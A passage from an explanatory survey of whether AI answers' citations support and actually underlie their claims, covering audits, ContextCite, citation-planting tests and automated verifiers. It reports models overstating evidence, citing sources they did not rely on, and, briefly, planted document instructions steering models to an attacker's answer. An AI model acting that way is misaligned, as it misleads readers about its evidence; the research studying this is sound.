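The judge gives a 0 when the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it, or leaves the judge uncertain. GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% therefore doesn't mean that more than half of its cited claims were false, or that the pages contradicted them.

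It is also unclear how much text the support judge received. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, perhaps 800 words, but the paper doesn't mention a limit for the support judge. If the same limit applied, a claim backed by a table near the end of a long report would have counted as unsupported.

The researchers manually reviewed 50–100 of the support judge's decisions to calibrate it, but don't report how often it agreed with people. The paper describes 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 reports per model and would fit 30. The large gap between relevance and support is probably real despite these problems, since it appears in every model, but small differences between models may not be.

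### Claims that have support but overstate it

A claim can have a supporting passage and still be stronger than the evidence as a whole. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this smoothing. In one of its examples, a report says that a training method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of uneven data across institutions, but the cited papers show only that the method reduces it.

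To measure smoothing, they extract a report's main conclusions and run two language-model agents over all the documents it cites. One agent collects evidence supporting each conclusion, and the other looks for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge compares each conclusion with both sets of evidence and scores its smoothing from 1 (none) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion materially overstates the evidence.

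The tests, published in October 2026, covered seven systems on four sets of research questions. Depending on the question set, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 23–32% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, 45–60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. The exact shares are uncertain because the scoring is subjective. A human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, although their scores were within one point of each other on 93% of all claims.

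One likely cause is that the agents rarely open the pages they cite. On one question set, Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna used search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, which may leave out the source's caveats about its findings.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave these two models the full text of the documents the models had cited and instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence. The share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced overstatement much less. Most conclusions in the new reports stayed similar but included more of the necessary qualifications.

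A number can also appear in a source that doesn't support the claim. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), human annotators took papers written by AI research agents and looked for each number in the agent's own files. Of the 53 numbers without support, 47 were real values from the wrong place, such as a different experiment or statistic, and six didn't appear in the files at all. A checker that only tests whether a number appears in the files would therefore miss most of these errors.

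### Audits of products in use

Two large audits in 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September. An automatic classifier found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements that they could check against a cited page. The classifier was stricter than human raters, and correcting for its errors raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3–68.6%). Of all statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview advised a parent whose child had bumped their head to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

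Overviews had no citations for 17.6% of the questions the researchers classified as high-risk and 6.4% of those they classified as low-risk. The difference was smaller among short, single-turn questions.

Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Where physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews contained one. Overviews with better-supported statements did not score higher for accuracy (the correlation was 0.01), and those without any citations did about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that the model wrote the answer first and found citations afterwards, so the answer did not rely on the cited pages.

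The lack of correlation between support and accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and a measure of support doesn't detect omissions. Noise in both automatic measures would also hide a modest relationship.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found much better support for claims about current events. Between March and April they issued 55,393 trending searches, about half of them on sports, and collected 7,583 overviews. They split these into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages supported 89.0% of them. The pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. For example, one overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its sources described a flyby. Only 7.5% of political searches triggered an overview,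 so the results are less informative about political news than about sport and entertainment.

Amani and colleagues studied chatbots instead, using conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, together with tests of four models from the same companies. The citation immediately after a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases. Another page cited in the same answer supported many of the remaining claims. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14–53% of claims had support only in search results the answer didn't cite, so the system had found the evidence but the user couldn't see it. At least 15–20% had no support in any of these pages.

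In this study, supported claims did tend to be more accurate. On ChatGPT, claims supported by the citation next to them averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 2.84 for claims with no support anywhere. This comparison of individual claims suits the question better than Agnoli and colleagues' comparison of whole answers. However, a language model assigned the scores, and human raters' scores were within one point of the model's only 67–77% of the time.

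### Why audits disagree

The counting rule alone can produce very different scores. The invented Springfield answer has the same four claims and five citations throughout this table:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Check each claim against its own citations, counting uncited claims as failures (ALCE recall) | 2 of 4, 50% |
| Do the same, but leave out uncited claims | 2 of 3, 67% |
| Check each claim against each of its citations separately (*Cited but Not Verified*) | 1 of 5, 20% |
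| Check each claim against every page cited anywhere in the answer (Xu and colleagues) | 3 of 4, 75% |

Under the last rule, the uncited claim about the plant's opening passes because the answer cites the news story elsewhere. The rule is reasonable for checking whether the answer stays within its sources, but less useful for predicting what a reader will find by clicking the link beside a claim.

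Even the names of the measures vary. Chaganti defines citation precision as the share of cited papers that also appear in the reference list of a particular human-written paper. When the small model could cite only papers from that list, its precision was 100% by definition, but at the shortest source length those papers supported only 37% of its cited claims.

The two audits of AI Overviews differ by 32 points even after correction for classifier errors. Xu and colleagues' rule probably explains part of the gap, since Amani and colleagues found that many claims are supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer. The audits also used different judges. Agnoli and colleagues used a small specialised classifier, and Xu and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast.

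Measured support also depends on the questions asked. Agnoli and colleagues mention that Oumi, the company behind their classifier, had earlier tested AI Overviews and found support for 67% of statements. Their own uncorrected figure was 47.1% with the same classifier, so the 20-point difference must come from something other than the classifier, such as harder questions, changes in the product or differences in how the software collected the pages. Within their health questions, support fell only from 52.2% for the simplest to 46.3% for the most complex, which suggests that complexity isn't the whole explanation.

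A support score is comparable only with others that use the same rule, judge and kind of question. For an operator who wants to know what users will find when they follow a citation, the most useful rule is to check each claim against all the sources cited for it, taken together, and to count uncited factual claims as failures. The operator should also record contradicted claims separately from those that are missing from the source. If Springfield's table lists 4.6% and the answer gives 4.1%, the answer needs correcting, whereas a correct 4.1% with a link to the tourism page needs only a better citation.

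## Whether the answer came from the cited source

A citation can support a claim that the system would have made without it. For example, the generator may write 4.1% from its weights and then link to the statistics office's table. An answer relies on a source when the source caused the system to give that answer. A reader can check support by comparing the claim with the source, but checking reliance requires finding out what the system would have written if the source had been different or missing.

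A system can also rely on a source that doesn't support its claim. Suppose a page reports that 4.1% of Springfield's workers have a second job, and the generator misreads it and writes that 4.1% are unemployed. A system can also take the figure from a news story and cite only the table, which supports the claim but isn't where the system got it.

The research literature uses "faithfulness" both for a source's support of an answer and for the answer's reliance on that source. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that references support the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah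 and colleagues, 2024) avoids the word and distinguishes "corroborative" sources, which support a statement, from "contributive" ones, which cause it.

### Deleting and altering sources

The simplest test is to delete the cited document and ask again. If the answer changes, it depended on the document. If the answer stays the same, it may have come from the model's weights or from another document that also contains it.

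The tester can learn more by altering the document. The tester changes 4.1% to 4.7% in a copy of the table and repeats the question. If the system now answers 4.7%, it is taking the figure from the table, even if its weights also contain the old one. KARLA applies this test on a large scale by swapping the facts of 400 entities. The false value should be plausible, because a model might reject an unemployment rate of 97% even if it follows the table in ordinary use.

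*CiteShade* (2026) proposes deleting each source in turn to see whether the cited source or an uncited one had the most influence on the answer. The test fails when two sources contain the same fact. If both the table and a press release give 4.1%, deleting either one does not change the answer, and the test wrongly suggests that neither mattered.

ContextCite deletes many sentences at once, at random, and works out each sentence's effect from the results:

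1. Split the documents into $d$ sentences and keep the answer that the model has already written.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences, each with a probability of one half. Record the selection as a list $v$, where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ remains and 0 if it is gone.
3. Compute $f(v)$, the probability that the model would write the same answer from the remaining text.
4. Repeat this for several random selections, and fit the weights $w_i$ in

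$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\;\approx\; b+\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of the answer, and $b$ is its estimated value with every sentence deleted. A large positive $w_i$ means that sentence $i$ made the answer much more likely. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs with random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas deleting the sentences one by one would have taken 98 runs.

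Random deletion also copes better with duplicates. Suppose the model gives "4.1%" a probability of 95% if it has the table, the press release or both, and 5% if it has neither. Deleting one at a time gives both a score of zero. Random deletion removes both about a quarter of the time, and the best-fitting weights are then about 2.9 each, half of the total change in log-odds. (The push towards zero would lower them a little.)

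Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which answered questions and summarised news. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite identified influential sentences at least as well as the alternatives, which included measuring how strongly the model attended to each sentence. They also planted instructions in the documents that made the models give an attacker's answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. An ordinary check for support might only show that no source backed the answer, which wouldn't help an engineer find the attack.

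The two kinds of check work well together. Llama-3-8B was better at checking whether its answer was correct when it received only the sentences that had most influenced that answer than when it received the full text. However, all these tests require control over the model's input, and ContextCite also requires access to the model's probabilities. The company that runs a chatbot can meet both conditions, but an outside auditor usually can't.

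### Citations that follow planted words

Wallat and colleagues suspected that models sometimes produce an answer from their weights and then cite a document that seems to match, which they call post-rationalization. To test this, they added a few irrelevant words to documents the model hadn't cited. If a model cites the document it used, this change shouldn't move the citation while the answer stays the same.

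The researchers used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model received five Wikipedia passages for each question and wrote a cited answer. They then took a cited phrase, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document and ran the model again. The phrase reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers, and they counted how often those answers cited the altered document for it.

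| Document that received the phrase | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper summarises this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but that figure is how often planting a phrase in a document led the model to cite it under one condition. The share of ordinary citations to documents the model didn't rely on could be much lower or higher. A moved citation also doesn't prove that the first answer came from the weights, because the model may have read the fact in the right document and then chosen its citation by matching words. Either way, its citation would be poor evidence of where the answer came from.

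*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a control and found much lower rates. In one case the model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

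Planting words in passages that the model had received but not cited for a claim moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These figures are lower than Wallat and colleagues' 57% partly because they counted only answers in which the phrase reappeared. Applying that rule would raise the 14.0% to roughly 20%, so most of the gap must come from other differences, such as the model, the prompt and the choice of words.

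The control repeated the test without the planted words. The model then cited none of the previously uncited passages, so planting caused all the citations in the main result. The control mattered more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without planting and 79–90% of the time with it, so the high rate after planting is not strong evidence of post-rationalization.

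The moved citations can be read more charitably, because the altered passage does contain the words after planting, and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but didn't check by hand how many cases it explains. This reading seems weak for the Batman example, where the planted fragment doesn't name the film.

Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to fix its citations. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None moved its citations significantly less often than the original, and one did so slightly more often on one set of questions. The study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 7 points, and the agents had to work from fixed passages instead of searching as they normally do. But the result makes sense, because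 the reward depends on the answer and a wrong citation doesn't reduce it.

### Looking inside the model and asking it

Studies of models' internal activity also suggest that choosing a citation may be partly separate from producing the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. The researchers then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to start a citation.

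Van Dort and Heuss found that whether a model cited a document depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. When the document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asked for Uganda's capital, the activity at "Uganda" in the question indicated that the name had appeared before. Changing the activity at that word could restore or remove the citation without any change to the question's wording. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. They conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering, but they studied one small model with a single document at a time and didn't trace how it produced the answer.

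A user could also ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion weights reply. After each model answered a simple factual question, the researchers removed or replaced the document in its stored internal state and then asked for the source. The reply never changed. They also tried replacing the stored state for the question and answer with the state from another run, in which the words were the same but the document was different. The reply then always matched the other run. So the models were using traces left from answering, not rereading the document to check whether it fitted the answer.

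This is better than a guess made afterwards, but the reply can still be wrong about whether the model relied on the document. A model given "The capital of France is Paris" answers "Paris" and reports that it used the document, though it would have given the same answer without it. The trace may record only that a supporting document was available. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model's original reply was the expected one, so their results don't measure how often such replies are accurate.

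### Copying by construction

Designers can avoid some of this uncertainty by having ordinary software copy the text or number from the source. For numbers, the strongest guarantee comes from having the model write placeholders. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called SymGen that does this. The model receives a table and writes a sentence such as "Springfield's unemployment rate was [rate, Springfield, 2025]." A program then replaces the placeholder with the value in that cell. A placeholder can also contain a calculation, such as the difference between two years. If the cell doesn't exist, the program prints "undefined", so the reader doesn't get an invented figure.

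In one version of SymGen, the model first writes ordinary text from the table and then rewrites it with placeholders. The displayed number still depends on the table, but the model could choose the wrong cell. In 20 summaries of basketball games, three of the paper's authors judged more than 99% of the references correct. Software that searched the table for matching values after the model had written ordinary text got only 35–46% right, presumably because many cells in a basketball table contain the same number.

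Nothing guarantees that the words around a placeholder match the cited source. Suppose a system writes "Unemployment fell from [2024 rate] to [2025 rate]" and the statistics office later revises the 2025 figure from 4.1% to 4.7%. The program will correctly update the number but leave the verb unchanged, producing the false sentence "Unemployment fell from 4.6% to 4.7%."

References like these save readers time but may not help them catch more mistakes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check game summaries, some of which contained a number that was wrong by one or two. When each number was linked to its cell, people took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at spotting the errors.

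When the source is text, software can copy the quotation. GopherCite forced the model's quotations to match their sources word for word. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a different method. Software divides the documents into sentences, the model writes its answer along with the positions of the sentences it cites, and the software extracts the text at those positions. The model never writes the quotation, so it can't misquote. Anthropic said in the May 2026 version that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents".

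A valid pointer doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim, and Onweller and colleagues found that working links often lead to pages that don't support it. The sentence Claude writes beside the extracted text is usually a paraphrase, which can go further than the source. Claude can also add claims without citations. In a worked example from Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a customer who has just checked out asks for a tracking number. The model cites a help page for the rule that the number arrives by email once an order ships, then adds, without a citation, that the order "likely hasn't shipped yet". That inference is sensible, but the help page contains no information about this order. The current documentation tells developers who ask for a citation for each extracted value to check that each value has one, because the system doesn't guarantee it.

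| Design | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation copied from the source | The quoted characters are in the source | The quotation omits a caveat, or the claim goes beyond it |
| Placeholder filled from a table | The number is the one in the chosen cell | The model chose the wrong cell, or the surrounding words are false |
| Citation by position | The pointer leads to a real passage | The passage doesn't support the claim, or a claim has no citation |

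Only the placeholder guarantees that the answer came from the cited source, and only for the number itself. A model can write a sentence from its weights and then point to a passage that agrees with it. When Anthropic (2025) launched its citations feature, it described the citations as references to the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". But extracting the cited text from a valid position doesn't establish that Claude used it.

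### When reliance matters

A reader who wants to know Springfield's unemployment rate can open the cited table, find 4.1% and stop there. Her belief then rests on the statistics office's figure, so it doesn't matter whether the generator took the number from the table or from its training. People also write down dates they remember and look up references afterward. Testing whether the generator relied on the table requires extra runs of the model, and this reader would learn nothing more about unemployment from the result.

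This argument works when one authoritative record can settle a claim, but it is weaker when sources disagree. Suppose nine studies find that the battery plant had little effect on unemployment and one finds a large effect. A system that has already generated "because a battery plant opened" can search for a source that agrees and cite the tenth study. A reader who checks the citation will find that it supports the claim, but she would have reached a different view if the answer had been based on all ten studies. Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine may be too complex for readers to check support themselves, so readers have to trust the process that produced the answer.

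Whether an answer relied on its cited source matters most to anyone who needs to predict how the system will behave. When the statistics office revises its table, only answers that relied on the table will change, and a figure from the model's weights may still cite the table that now contradicts it. A model that answers from memory may also get good citation scores on well-known facts but not on obscure ones, which it remembers less well. An operator can test for both problems by putting plausible false rates for a sample of large and small cities into a private copy of the database and counting how many answers use them.

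## Separate checkers that test claims before they are shown

A system can run its draft answer through a verifier and show the user only the claims that pass, rather than citing sources and leaving the user to check the claims.

Suppose the draft is "Springfield's unemployment rate was 4.1% in 2025. It was the lowest in the state." The verifier splits the draft into claims and restores missing context, so the second claim becomes "Springfield's unemployment rate was the lowest in the state in 2025." It gathers evidence for each claim, from the passages the generator received or from a new search, and judges whether the evidence entails the claim. The rate passes if the evidence includes the statistics office's table. If the table covers only ten of the state's cities, the ranking fails. The system can then delete the sentence, rewrite it as "the lowest of the ten cities in the table", or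 send the claim to a stronger checker or a human reviewer.

### Splitting an answer into claims

The usual method of splitting comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They define an atomic fact as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. If $\mathcal A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in an answer $y$, and $\mathcal C$ is a trusted source, the answer's score is

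$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal A_y}\mathbb 1[\,\mathcal C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

A model's FActScore is the percentage of atomic facts in its answers that a source supports, averaged over the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues had people check biographies by three systems against Wikipedia, at a cost of about \$4 per biography. The 2022 version of ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Its sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a verdict on a whole sentence would often have been partly wrong.

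The formula assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well, but the claim that a battery plant lowered unemployment doesn't. A report that gets ten trivial facts about Springfield right and the unemployment rate wrong would still score 91%.

To avoid the cost of human checking, Min and colleagues had one language model split each biography into facts and another judge each fact against retrieved Wikipedia passages. With the best setup for each system, the automatic scores came within 2 points of the human ones. However, the best setup for judging individual facts didn't always give the most accurate total. ChatGPT judged single facts better, but it mostly erred by approving unsupported ones, which inflated the total. A weaker judge made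 errors in both directions that largely cancelled out. Errors that cancel out are fine for ranking models, but a verifier that screens answers needs to be right about each claim the user will read.

Splitting sentences into separate facts doesn't always improve the verdicts. In *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), a paper on small fact-checking models, splitting each sentence into two to four facts raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered that of the paper's own best model by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. Splitting seems more useful for longer passages. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a checker that correctly judged 15 news summaries that one of its component models got wrong. It got eight of these right by reading the summary one sentence at a time and finding a single wrong detail.

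Restoring context didn't help in the *MiniCheck* tests either. GPT-4 rewrote between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, and accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. The documents were already on the right topic, so the checkers could probably identify what "it" referred to. A verifier that has to search for its own evidence doesn't start with such a document, and a search for "It was the lowest in the state" is unlikely to find Springfield's unemployment rate.

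### Small checkers and language models as judges

The simplest verifier is a general-purpose language model that receives a claim and some evidence and answers whether the evidence supports the claim. The software can read off a score from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$P(\text{support})=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

This score is useful for ranking claims, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the evidence supports 80% of such claims.

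Calling a large model for every claim is expensive, and Tang, Laban and Durrett showed that a small model trained on the right examples could do nearly as well. For each fact in a claim, they had GPT-4 write two sentences that support the fact only when taken together, and then a document containing all the sentences. They then removed one of these sentences to make a similar document that no longer supported the claim. A model can't tell the two documents apart by topic, so it has to learn to check every fact and to combine information from different sentences. Their best model, with 770 million parameters, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost \$0.24 with their model and \$107 with GPT-4.

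Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker keeps and the share of unsupported claims that it catches. A checker that approves everything therefore scores 50%, no matter how few claims are unsupported. The LLM-AggreFact test combines several datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document.

Accuracy has risen slowly since then. In November 2026 the two best results on LLM-AggreFact were about 79.5%, from GauntletScore and nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model. An eleventh dataset had been added to the test by then. On the original ten, GauntletScore averages 78.7%, 3.4 points above GPT-4's result from 2024. Accuracy has barely improved on one of the ten, which was made from questions that experts wrote. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on it and GauntletScore 60.0%.

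GauntletScore asks models from different companies about each part of a claim. Two fast models, Readers A and B, read every claim. A slower general-purpose model, Reader C, also reads the claim unless the first two both rate it as supported with high confidence. The fast models settled 20% of the claims this way and were right on 98.7% of them. Evidence against a claim counts only if two readers agree. The table compares the percentage scores of the whole system and each reader alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

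| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 |
| Reader A | 89.5 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
| Reader B | 89.0 | 66.6 | 77.8 |
| Reader C | 79.7 | 79.5 | 79.6 |

The difference between GauntletScore and Reader C is not statistically significant, so combining three models may not have made the verdicts more accurate than the best single model's. GauntletScore rejects fewer supported claims than Reader C but misses more unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They released its verdicts, so others can confirm the score, but they keep the code and the readers' identities secret.

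Ordinary software can check some numerical claims. *Beyond fabrication*, which traced numbers in AI-written papers back to the agents' files, compared a rule-based program with a language-model judge, Claude Opus 5.5. The judge accepted 102 claims, 91 of them correctly. When the program and the judge both accepted a claim, they were right 51 times out of 52, but they agreed on only about half of the traceable claims. The paper recommends letting the program approve what it can and using the judge to sort the rest for human review.

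Similar wording can mislead both kinds of checker. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect accidental matches by removing the strongest piece of evidence, or changing its formatting, and measuring how much the claim's support falls. Changing the formatting is a sensible test, but removing evidence could penalise well-founded claims that have only one source. Springfield's official rate, for example, may appear in just one table.

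### Checkers that search for evidence

LLM-AggreFact supplies the document for each claim. When a model answers from its weights, there may be no document, so the verifier has to find one. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator from 2024, splits a long answer into facts, rewrites each one to stand alone and drops those irrelevant to the question. It then searches Google for each remaining fact and judges it from the results. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the original version used GPT-3.5. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced human annotators 72% of the time and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. These figures suggest the annotators made many mistakes, but don't show how many false claims SAFE missed.

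*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how often checkers labelled unsupported claims as supported. The table gives the results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers that people annotated. The number of searches is an average over this test and one other.

| Checker | Unsupported claims passed | Searches per answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 65.6% | 106.9 |
| VeriScore | 50.3% | 19.2 |
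| Claude Opus 4.8, without search | 42.1% | 0 |
| VeriFastScore | 36.3% | 15.6 |
| EAVer | 35.9% | 3.1 |

VeriScore checks only claims that evidence could settle, not opinions. VeriFastScore uses a trained model to extract and judge claims at the same time. EAVer, a model with 8 billion weights, groups claims about the same subject, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses what it finds for the whole group. More searching didn't guarantee better checking, and even the best of these systems accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

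An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a claim is false. *HALLMARK* (2026) studies verifiers that check whether the references in a paper exist. When a reference was flagged if any one of three databases had no match, 73% of genuine references were wrongly flagged. Requiring all three to have no match cut this to 5% but missed more references with altered details. Lookups can also fail because a database is offline or has begun to require a key, and a verifier should record these failures as search errors, not missing records.

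### Rules translated into logic

Some claims follow from written rules, and a formal checker can test them by deduction. Suppose Springfield pays a retraining grant to residents who worked at least 26 weeks in the past year. A person or a language model translates the rule into a logical formula:

$$\text{eligible}\;\leftrightarrow\;\text{resident}\,\wedge\,\text{weeks}\ge 26$$

A chatbot then writes, "You live in Springfield and worked 24 weeks, so you are eligible." The checker extracts the values from this sentence, and a program called a solver finds that they contradict the formula. Given the formula and the values, the solver's conclusion is certain, unlike a language model's judgment.

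Amazon sells this approach as Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for building AI applications. *VERAFI* (2025) describes the underlying method. Language models translate rules from ordinary language into SMT-LIB, a standard format for solvers, and keep a plain-language version beside each formal rule, so a person who knows the policy can compare the two.

Mistakes can still enter during translation. If the model turns "at least 26" into "more than 26", the solver will wrongly reject everyone who worked exactly 26 weeks, and each rejection will have a valid proof. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a formal checker for the actions of AI agents, likewise limits its guarantees to the formal specification and trusted inputs. If the user worked 30 weeks but the chatbot misread her file, the checker can't detect the mistake from the sentence alone.

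A company's accuracy figure for a formal checker therefore means little unless the test covers the translation of both the rules and the answers, ideally on policies that the company didn't choose. *PL-Guard* (2026) tested the whole process for a different system, though with safety rules instead of factual claims. A language model estimated whether each condition in a rule held, and a logic program drew the conclusion. The share of unsafe requests that the system complied with fell from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% for a language-model judge. But the system also wrongly refused 14.4% of safe requests, compared with 5.2% for the judge. An automated evaluator produced these figures too, so they may contain its errors.

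Few of the claims in a typical answer follow from rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses formal methods for constraints that a program can decide and language models for free text. In the Springfield answer, a program could check the rate and the ranking against a complete table, but a solver can't decide whether the plant caused the fall without a formal account of what else affects unemployment.

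### What a verifier's error rates mean

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. A verifier catches 80 of the false claims and wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 true ones.

| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 855 | 45 |
| False claims | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 875 | 125 |

In a batch of 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, the verifier passes 875 and rejects 125. Of the passed claims, 20 (2.3%) are false, compared with 10% without the verifier. But 45 of the rejected claims (36%) are true. That share is high even though the verifier rejects only 5% of true claims, because there are nine times as many true claims as false ones.

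In general, if a share $e$ of claims is false, and the verifier catches a share $c$ of the false claims and rejects a share $r$ of the true ones, then

$$\text{false among passed}=\frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c)+(1-e)(1-r)}\qquad \text{mistaken among rejected}=\frac{(1-e)r}{(1-e)r+ec}$$

This verifier is better than the ones tested on LLM-AggreFact. At GauntletScore's rates from the sample, and counting unsupported claims as false, 2.9% of passed claims would be false and 67% of rejected claims would be true. Most of the harm would then come from rejecting true claims, which the user would never see or somebody would have to review.

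The share of rejections that are mistaken rises as generators improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were false, the verifier in the example would catch 8 of them and reject about 50 true ones, so 86% of its rejections would be mistakes. *HALLMARK* calculates that if 2% of references are false, even the most precise language-model verifier it tested would be right about only one flag in six. An operator who upgrades the generator should measure the verifier again, because a threshold that helped at a 10% error rate may do more harm than good at 1%.

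### When the generator and the verifier share blind spots

The verifier in the example might catch 80 false claims from an unrelated generator but only 40 from a generator with the same gaps in its knowledge. With the second generator, 60 of the 915 claims that passed, about 6.6%, would be false. The number of wrongly rejected claims wouldn't change, so an operator who looked only at complaints about rejected claims wouldn't notice that more false claims were passing.

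Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models on nine tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. They define a verifier's gain as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them. In the Springfield-style example above, the gain is 97.7% − 90% = 7.7 points, and the shared blind spots cut it to 3.4 points. Across their tests, the gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked answers from related models, and largest when it checked answers from another family. Models that were better at answering questions were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and related models.

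Besides shared blind spots, another explanation is that two of the newer families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, already checked their own work while answering in 96% and 73% of their outputs, which left fewer errors for a second check to find. The verifiers also had no documents to consult. A verifier with access to the statistics office's table depends less on what it learned in training, so the effect may be smaller in that case.

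A verifier might also favour text from models in its own family because of its style. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference in any of the three families it examined. These studies are hard to compare because a judge that scores its own family highly may simply be recognising better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses this problem in detail.

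For fact-checking, it matters most whether a verifier is more likely to accept its own mistakes than another model's. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this by having six models judge the same 1,200 answers to questions about medical images. Half the answers were wrong, and the models were not told which model had written each one. The paper concludes that a general preference for their own answers couldn't fully explain how the models treated their own errors. The risk that a verifier shares the generator's errors therefore seems better established than a general bias towards models from its own family. Choosing a verifier from another family is a simple precaution, but an operator should still measure how many of the generator's errors it catches.

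### What repairs achieve

When a checker rejects a claim, the system still has a faulty answer. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (August 2026), Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat compared three kinds of repair using RAGTruth, a set of AI-written answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. A Qwen model then checked the flagged answers claim by claim and rejected 3,014 of 7,926 claims.

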